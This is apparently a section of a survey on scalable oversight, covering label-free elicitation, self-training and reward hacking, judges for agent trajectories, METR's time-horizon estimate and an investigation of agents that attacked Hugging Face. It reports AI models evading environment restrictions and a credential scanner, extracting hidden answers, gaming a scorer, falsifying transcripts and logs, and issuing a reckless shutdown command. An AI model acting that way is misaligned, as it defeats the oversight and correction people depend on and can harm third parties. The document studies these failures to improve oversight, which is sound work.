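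In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods that use less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and reward hacking as it relies less on independent evidence. The strongest results on self-verification fit this view. DeepSeek used mathematicians to label the first examples and grade the final proofs, and ScalePRM's designers could tell that a rising reward was false because they had benchmarks with known answers.

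With self-verification, a limited amount of outside judgement can therefore support much more training, as DeepSeek's last two rounds, which used no human labels, suggest. But self-verification can't show that the outside judgement was sound. An expert who shared the model's mistakes would examine the 50 answers and wrongly conclude that the verifier was working.

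## Eliciting what a model knows without labels

When developers train a model on expert judgement, they also train it on the experts' mistakes. Label-free elicitation relies instead on the model's own consistency or confidence. Its premise is that a model pretrained only to predict text already represents much of what people would want to teach it, such as whether a proof is correct or which of two answers is more helpful, so further training only has to draw that knowledge out.

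*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites some support for the idea that a pretrained model's first answer may understate what it knows. Given enough attempts, pretrained models can solve about as many problems as versions trained further with verifiable rewards. Researchers have also found signals inside models that track whether the models' reasoning is correct.

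Eliciting a judgement means getting the model to label a given claim as true or false. Self-training instead aims to make the model solve more problems by rewarding the answers it already favours. Judgements are more useful for oversight because developers can use them to grade other work.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

In 2022, Collin Burns and others introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives confident, opposite values to a statement and its negation. Many features besides truth fit that description. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could instead pick up whether a character in the prompt agreed with the statement.

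Wen and colleagues tried to narrow the search with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

To calculate the first term, the algorithm hides one label, gives the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

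Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented, $\alpha$ is 50 (the paper's starting value), and each contradictory pair counts once.

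| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Contradictions | Probability of each label given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0 | 0.90 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 0.70 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0 | 0.20 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 2 | 0.95 | −12.3 |

The labels in the third row follow no rule, so the model can't predict them. The labels in the second row follow a rule as simple as the first row's, because they always mark the more harmful option. The first row scores higher than the second only because the model understands the word "harmless".

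The last row scores best of all, because a uniform pattern is very easy to predict and two contradictions cost only two points. Wen and colleagues met the same problem in practice: maximising the score still left many contradictions. Their algorithm therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, preferring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already labelled. It can also return to a labelled claim.
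3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent labels for the two claims and chooses the pair with the best score.
5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

With the paper's settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points at the start, but less than a 1% chance after several thousand steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. In one test, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

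### How ICM compares with true labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 models on the labels that ICM produced. The models had four tasks: judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and identifying which of two blog posts a man had written.

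| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Author's gender | Not reported | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

Without any examples, the pretrained models scored about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. ICM's performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore about 0.96 on GSM8K and 0.97 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, its lead over human labels is only 2.5 points on a test of 933 comparisons, so that result is less certain.

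The task of identifying an author's gender is the most relevant to oversight, because models do it much better than people. Wen and colleagues chose it for that reason, not to make models better at it. Five human annotators averaged only 60% accuracy, so their labels would have been unreliable. ICM still elicited nearly as much of the model's ability as true labels could.

The team also used a faster version of ICM with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels when both were scored by the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

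Comparing the reward models shows more clearly when human labels are worth collecting. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the label-free reward model outperformed one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. A reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the label-free one, and it was the only reward model to do substantially better than chance on two hard test sets.

ICM can't elicit a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better than any that didn't, then asked the model which poem was better without telling it the rule. ICM did no better than guessing. People therefore still have to say what they want, and Wen and colleagues add that people must check whether the model has understood the instruction as intended.

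### Simpler methods and a failed reproduction

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that much simpler methods perform almost as well as ICM. On Alpaca, giving the model one example with a random label brought it within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The example apparently helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

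On GSM8K, random labels reached only about 61% accuracy, compared with 68% for true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of this gap by bootstrapping, which uses the model's own predictions from one round as examples in the next. Some of ICM's apparent improvement was therefore easy to achieve without ICM. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which made the untrained models look weaker than they were.

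The TruthfulQA result may have a more serious flaw, because the consistency rule for that dataset used information from the answer key. The rule grouped answers by whether their true labels matched. If a question had several wrong answers, the rule implied that they were either all true or all false, so recognising one obvious error was enough to label the rest.

Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code, although the original team confirmed their settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm finished labelling the 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, Wen and colleagues report that one of their team independently replicated the findings with another model and separate code. The method may therefore work but depend heavily on implementation details.

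With over ten times as many examples, training on true labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing from the extra data, and accuracy for some fell to between 50% and 55%. This fits the premise that a model's own labels can draw out only what it already knows.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Self-training methods apply the same premise to solving problems. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. GRPO then updates the model as if the label had come from an answer key.

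The effect depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Here are three possible groups of 20 solutions:

| Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Correct rewards | Advantage of right answers | Advantage of the most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 of 20 | +1.11 | −0.90 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 of 20 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 14, with no answer given more than 3 times | 14 of 20 | −0.50 | +2.00 |

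In the first group, the right answer wins with a plurality of 45%, so every solution gets the correct reward. In the second group, a wrong answer wins with 50%, so training makes that answer more common and penalises the seven right solutions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes how such an answer can gain a larger share of the vote in each round, and corrects this by checking solutions with an outside tool.

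*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (2026)* separates two causes of a wrong label. The model's most probable answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, or it may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples helps only in the first case.

The third group shows what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The label is wrong, but most of the other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly earn 0. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 exam, only 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when most rewards are correct, though, training can make a wrong answer more likely. This happens in the third group, where 70% of the rewards are correct but the only solutions with a positive advantage are wrong.

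Even so, the model's AIME score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one of them, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. On another exam, a smaller Qwen model scored over 20 points higher after training than its own majority vote had scored before, so it had learned to do more than repeat its initial votes.

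Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split the MATH-500 problems into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. It may largely have learned to stop once it had an answer. The gain on the hardest problems was smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

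### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward the model for being sure of what it writes. *Beyond Majority Voting (2025)* describes a measure called token confidence, which uses the $k$ most probable next tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. With four possible next tokens and $k = 4$, if one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, confidence is 3.46 and entropy is 0.17. If all four have a probability of 0.25, both measures are 1.39. A method can therefore make the model's predictions more concentrated by rewarding either high confidence or low entropy.

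Confidence-based rewards don't require a final answer that can be compared with others, so in principle they could apply to an essay or a research plan. But they give the highest reward to a model that is certain, even when it is wrong. Confidence is useful only to the extent that it correlates with correctness, and training for confidence can weaken that correlation.

### What happens when self-training continues

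In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long rewards from majority votes keep working. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, with 32 solutions to each problem, and tested it on other exams. With two of the sets, its best scores essentially matched those from training on true answers.

On the third and largest set, with about 17,000 problems, the model improved for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. At its best, it reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers, which kept improving. On one of the other sets, performance also collapsed after more than two passes through the data. The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell.

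After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This is a clear case of reward hacking. If all 32 solutions end in the same answer, they all match the majority and get the full reward, whatever the question was. Equal rewards give no training signal, so further training can't easily lead the model out of this state.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of questions with known answers to choose when. This works where such answers exist, but the method then needs labels.

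Zuo and colleagues had been more optimistic. They argued that majority voting reduces reward hacking because the reward comes from the model itself, and wrote of "unbounded lifelong learning". Experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, which used one of the same models and a very similar reward, suggest that the early gains are real but that the improvement doesn't continue indefinitely.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

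A higher score after training also doesn't show that the reward contained useful information. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model about as much as correct ones, and that techniques that work on one family of models often fail on another.

Wen and colleagues mention that random rewards raised the benchmark scores of Qwen models but not of Llama models, and they attribute the difference to test questions leaking into Qwen's training data. Another possibility is that almost any training makes the model use helpful behaviors it had already learned, such as finishing its answers.

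This casts doubt on many reports of successful self-training, because most of them used Qwen models and mathematics. It doesn't explain all of them, since majority voting also helped Llama models in the *TTRL* experiments, and the ICM results came from Llama and Claude. A fair test of a label-free reward should compare it with a random reward as well as with the untrained model.

### Which models can learn from weak supervision

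Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. They trained the models with very few examples, with wrong answers mixed into the answer key, or with rewards based on the model's own output.

Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, and only in mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved at science, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse in every setting.

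Wrong answers in the answer key did surprisingly little harm. The researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of error majority voting makes. Most models still did well when 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong, while Llama models did clearly worse once 50% were wrong. A few correct labels can apparently be enough to improve a model that already has knowledge of the subject.

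The successful models were those whose written steps supported their final answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues call this reasoning faithfulness, though they don't mean that the steps report how the model produced the answer. With eight training examples, Llama nearly reached its highest training reward in 55 training steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama seems to have memorised the answers without learning how to reach them.

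To test whether better preparation would help, the team then trained a Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After that, the model improved even when majority votes supplied the reward. The same preparation did not work when it used only final solutions, without the reasoning. But the team had kept only worked solutions with correct answers, so the label-free stage still depended on the labels used to select them.

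*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* argues that although ICM and similar methods use no labels themselves, the whole process is semi-supervised because it starts with a model pretrained on human text.

### Tests on more realistic data

The usual benchmarks make elicitation easier than it would be in practice. They contain about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages. They used them to test several label-free methods, including CCS and bootstrapping, along with methods that train on an easy labelled task and rely on generalisation to a harder one.

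The first set of tests added a distracting feature to mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2.

The results of a test with real political statements were more worrying. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, because political leaning was the more prominent feature.

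Canavan and colleagues also had models look for malicious sequences of computer commands. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real use, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. Training instead on the simple labelled task of saying which of two numbers is larger did better with a 70-billion-parameter model (0.87) but not with an 8-billion-parameter one (0.67).

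The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. All the methods were about equally confident about both, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which questions the model can answer.

Combining several label-free predictors, or adding easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM, which takes a lot of compute to run, but one of the methods they did test had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's in earlier work. They also left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, and their models answered without a chain of thought. Some of these failures may therefore be avoidable.

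### Labels that are consistent and false

The main objection to label-free elicitation is that a set of answers can be consistent and still be false. ICM rewards labels that follow a rule the model can predict. That rule could be "what is true", but it could also be "what most people believe", which a model trained on human writing has been heavily trained to predict.

Suppose a model has to label 100 claims, and popular belief is right about 90 of them. If the model predicts each label with a probability of 0.90 when the labels follow the truth and 0.93 when they follow belief, the ICM score favours belief by

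$$50 \times 100 \times \log\frac{0.93}{0.90} \approx 164 \text{ points}$$

The resulting labels are wrong about exactly the ten claims that people get wrong, which are the ones overseers need help with. The labels are still 90% accurate, which would look like a success on most benchmarks.

For example, a model trained only on physics texts from 1880 could easily predict claims about the luminiferous aether from one another. Treating the aether as real would contradict little else in those texts, so neither part of the ICM score would reveal the error.

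Two results answer this objection by showing that a model's concept of truth is not just an average of human opinion. On TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong, ICM mostly produced the true answers, though the leak described above weakens that evidence. On the task about authors' gender, ICM did far better than the human annotators.

However, in both cases people had already written text from which the right answers could be recovered. Somebody has corrected each of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and bloggers' writing contains traces of their gender. But perhaps nobody has written anything correct about whether an experiment shows that a more capable model is safe. The political statements also show that a model can have information about accuracy and still base its labels on a more prominent feature.

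The difficulty is greater still for questions of value, where people often disagree about what would make a widely held view wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements.

Label-free methods therefore seem most useful where a model knows the answer and labels are available but expensive. The comparison between 512 and 5,000 human labels supports using them this way, which would relieve the shortage of expert time that Shlegeris describes. The methods are much less proven as a remedy for errors that all experts share. They are attractive for this purpose because they don't copy those errors from labels, but the model may have learned the same errors from the experts' books.

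Developers would also struggle to notice a failure. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. No test set exists for that task, so an inadequate method could go undetected until it failed catastrophically. They recommend testing new methods on data with the known difficulties built in. This matters more now that AI agents are also inventing label-free methods. None of their tests covers a model that deliberately gives coherent but false answers.

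## Judging long agent trajectories

Besides writing answers, an AI agent opens websites, edits files and runs programs, sometimes for days. Someone then has to judge its trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), observations and final result. The methods discussed so far are mostly for judging finished text, such as a proof or a label, but an agent's finished work may look good without showing how the agent produced it.

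OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of a model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and several later record entries cited its work. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions and submitted its results on GitHub.

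A judge of this run has three separate questions to answer:

- Did the agent succeed? Yes, the new schedule worked.
- How did it succeed? The research was legitimate, but the model disobeyed its instructions and bypassed a security measure to publish it.
- Did it do harm on the way? It disclosed work that it had been told to keep internal. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it.

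An outcome reward measures only whether the agent succeeded. To answer the other two questions, someone has to go through the run. This is harder than reading a long answer because a screenshot shows the page an agent is looking at but not what its earlier clicks changed elsewhere, and there may be one forbidden step among a thousand ordinary ones.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge checks every step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of $n$ steps is

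$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

| Steps in the run | Harmless runs with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

To bring the share of harmless 1,000-step runs that are wrongly flagged down to 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 19,500. In practice, the judge's errors probably cluster in certain runs, which helps a little. For example, a judge that mistakes ordinary security testing for an attack might flag one run 50 times and most others not at all.

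Judging each run as a whole avoids this build-up. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, only one harmless run in 1,000 would need a second look. But a judge that is accurate on single steps may be much less accurate when it has to assess a thousand of them together.

Checking steps separately also fails when no single step looks wrong. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into disguised pieces that the scanner didn't recognise. The model wrote that its aim was to get past the scanner, so a judge that read the whole run could have caught it easily.

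### How well models judge web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge agent trajectories. It contains 1,302 trajectories from four models that carried out tasks on websites, such as shopping or updating a work schedule. Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and for repetition that made no progress. On a sample that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

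The main measure was precision, the share of runs passed by a judge that had succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judge models, at 69.8%, and passed 83.1% of the successful runs. If an agent were trained on the runs GPT-4o passed, about three in ten of its training examples would be failures.

The benchmarks' own scoring programs made the opposite mistake, marking many successful attempts as failures. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. In one task, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The program required the exact text "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence.

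Errors like these matter less if they affect all agents equally, but they didn't. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both automatic methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts put it 9 points below. The judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and the others by 5 to 9.

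The judge may have overrated Qwen because it tended to accept what agents wrote about their own work. In one run, Qwen had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that this was the right product, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge reported a purchase.

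Side effects were even harder to detect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge, caught at most 76.4% of the runs with side effects, and only 7.2% of its flags were correct. The reported detection rates are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) having side effects. If that guess is right, flagging runs at random would have been almost as precise. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions but saw at most the final page, which might not show what an earlier click had changed.

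Giving a judge more material didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini's success judgments were slightly less precise when it was given both a screenshot and a text version of the final page (62.1%) than when it was given the screenshot alone (64.5%).

Judging from summaries seems risky too. In one existing design, Llama 3.3 summarised the changes from page to page and then judged the run from those summaries, with a precision of 52.5%. The same model reached 67.7% when it read the agent's reasoning and actions and the final page. The designs also used different prompts and rating scales, so summarising may not explain the whole gap.

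These judges all date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. But they still tend to believe the agent, as the review of the Hugging Face incident below found.

### Newer tests and checklists

Several benchmarks from 2026 cover parts of the problem that a single verdict on success leaves out. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers computer-use agents, whose runs can take hundreds of steps. For each step, the judge must identify the agent's subgoal and decide whether it was feasible and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it.

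*OSWorld-Pro* compares the judge's labels with human ones using macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. This matters for oversight because the steps worth finding are usually rare. If an agent makes progress in 95% of its steps, a judge that always answers "progress" is 95% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

Because expert labels are scarce, *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a correct trajectory in one of nine ways, so the better version is known in advance. It tests whether judges prefer longer runs regardless of what the extra steps add, and whether they miss calls to tools that don't exist or wrong values passed to real ones. Failing such a test clearly shows a problem with the judge, but passing is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because an agent trying to hide something won't necessarily make these kinds of mistakes.

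*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on 931 trajectories of agents operating phone apps. It reports that misjudging even 10–15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank, and that agents trained with rewards from higher-scoring judges perform better.

Another approach is to let the judge inspect the environment itself, which might reveal changes that the trajectory doesn't show. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that are also agents and can do this.

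*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. An agent explores a project's code and writes a checklist for the problem. A judge then scores proposed changes against the checklist without running tests, which saves the work of setting up every project to run them.

They had a model write several solutions to each problem in SWE-bench Verified and used the checklist to choose between them. With this method, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B scored 54.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 40.6%, at least 3.5 points more than with the best alternative they tried. Writing specific, unambiguous criteria required exploring the code. But the checklist covers only the finished change, not the steps the agent took to produce it, so a solution copied from the project's later history could satisfy every item.

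### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

A judgement about conduct can also determine how capable a model appears to be. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimates of 11 and 270 hours mentioned earlier come from this test. METR used over 100 tasks, which would take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer.

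METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR could count these runs as failures, drop them or count them as successes.

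The effect is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows its success rate under each rule, next to METR's real estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
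| Dropped | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the example, the rule alone determines whether a day-long task is beyond the model's limit, exactly at it or well within it. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

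None of the three rules is clearly right. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

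Even the 11.3 hours depends on how well METR detects cheating, since a missed cheat would count as an honest success. METR (2025) earlier used simple monitoring of models' reasoning to find and catalogue reward hacking in its evaluations. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, so the same model might get a different time horizon with different instructions.

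METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it means the main test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

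### Reading the record of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to share a message board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

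Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and the contents of the message board, to which the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They published their findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

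The transcripts were too long for anyone to read them all in time. Many ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts come to about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 working years to read. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the material, and spot-checked the results by hand where they could. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

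The investigators also had to check whether their transcripts covered the relevant activity. OpenAI had first given them about 285, which turned out to contain only about 30% of it. It then supplied 1,196, selected by a search for any agent that had used the message board. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimate that they ended up with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

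Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's own account, had earlier described the incident as a break-in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

The evidence for the new conclusion comes partly from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons they gave in their chains of thought, with more than one allowed per agent. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as trying to help their fellow agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

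These numbers are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. If GPT-5.6 Sol had mislabelled 15 of the 60, the two motives would have been equally common.

The agents' circumstances support the conclusion better. Many had decided, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way. The agents had also worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, so stolen solutions would have been of little use to them. They held back because they believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, although OpenAI was not using such a judge.

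Because of that mistaken belief, the agents tried to falsify the record, which should worry anyone who judges trajectories. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents tampered with tool calls so that the transcript doesn't match what the computer did. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that more careful tampering would have been harder to spot. Agents also edited some logs, though not the ones used to produce the transcripts. A trajectory judge evidently needs a record that the agent can't access, especially if the agent expects to be judged.

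The investigators disclosed how much they had to trust their analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as GPT-4o had done with web agents. It was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

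Some findings depend on this more than others. The message count comes from the board itself, and the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Findings that something was rare are less secure, because a reader that was too charitable could easily have missed a few clearer examples. For instance, the searches found very little reasoning about hiding from people and only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, none of which led to a report.

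OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information, but it agreed on the seven questions with the investigators. Six closely matched questions METR had proposed earlier, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The investigators took no payment. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Few incidents are likely to get this much attention, because the review used $400,000 of computing for one week of activity.

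### Monitoring a run while it happens

A review after the fact can't stop an attack. After the GitHub submission, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor to catch such behavior during a session, according to its July 2026 post on the incident. The monitor checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

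OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had become worse at this during long runs. This suggests some violations come from forgetting an instruction rather than deciding to ignore it, but the GitHub case and the blocked scanner show that forgetting doesn't explain all of them.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model didn't always misbehave in the same way the second time, so the test doesn't show how large the improvement was.

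The label "low severity" also deserves some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and nothing happened only because the command timed out. Issuing the command was reckless, even though it did no harm.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. False alarms matter because users who have approved many harmless sessions may stop looking closely, and they usually want the work to continue.

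At the time of the post, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. That statement concerns internal use of one model. The post doesn't mention the evaluation runs that led to the Hugging Face attack, though those runs took place only one to two weeks earlier.

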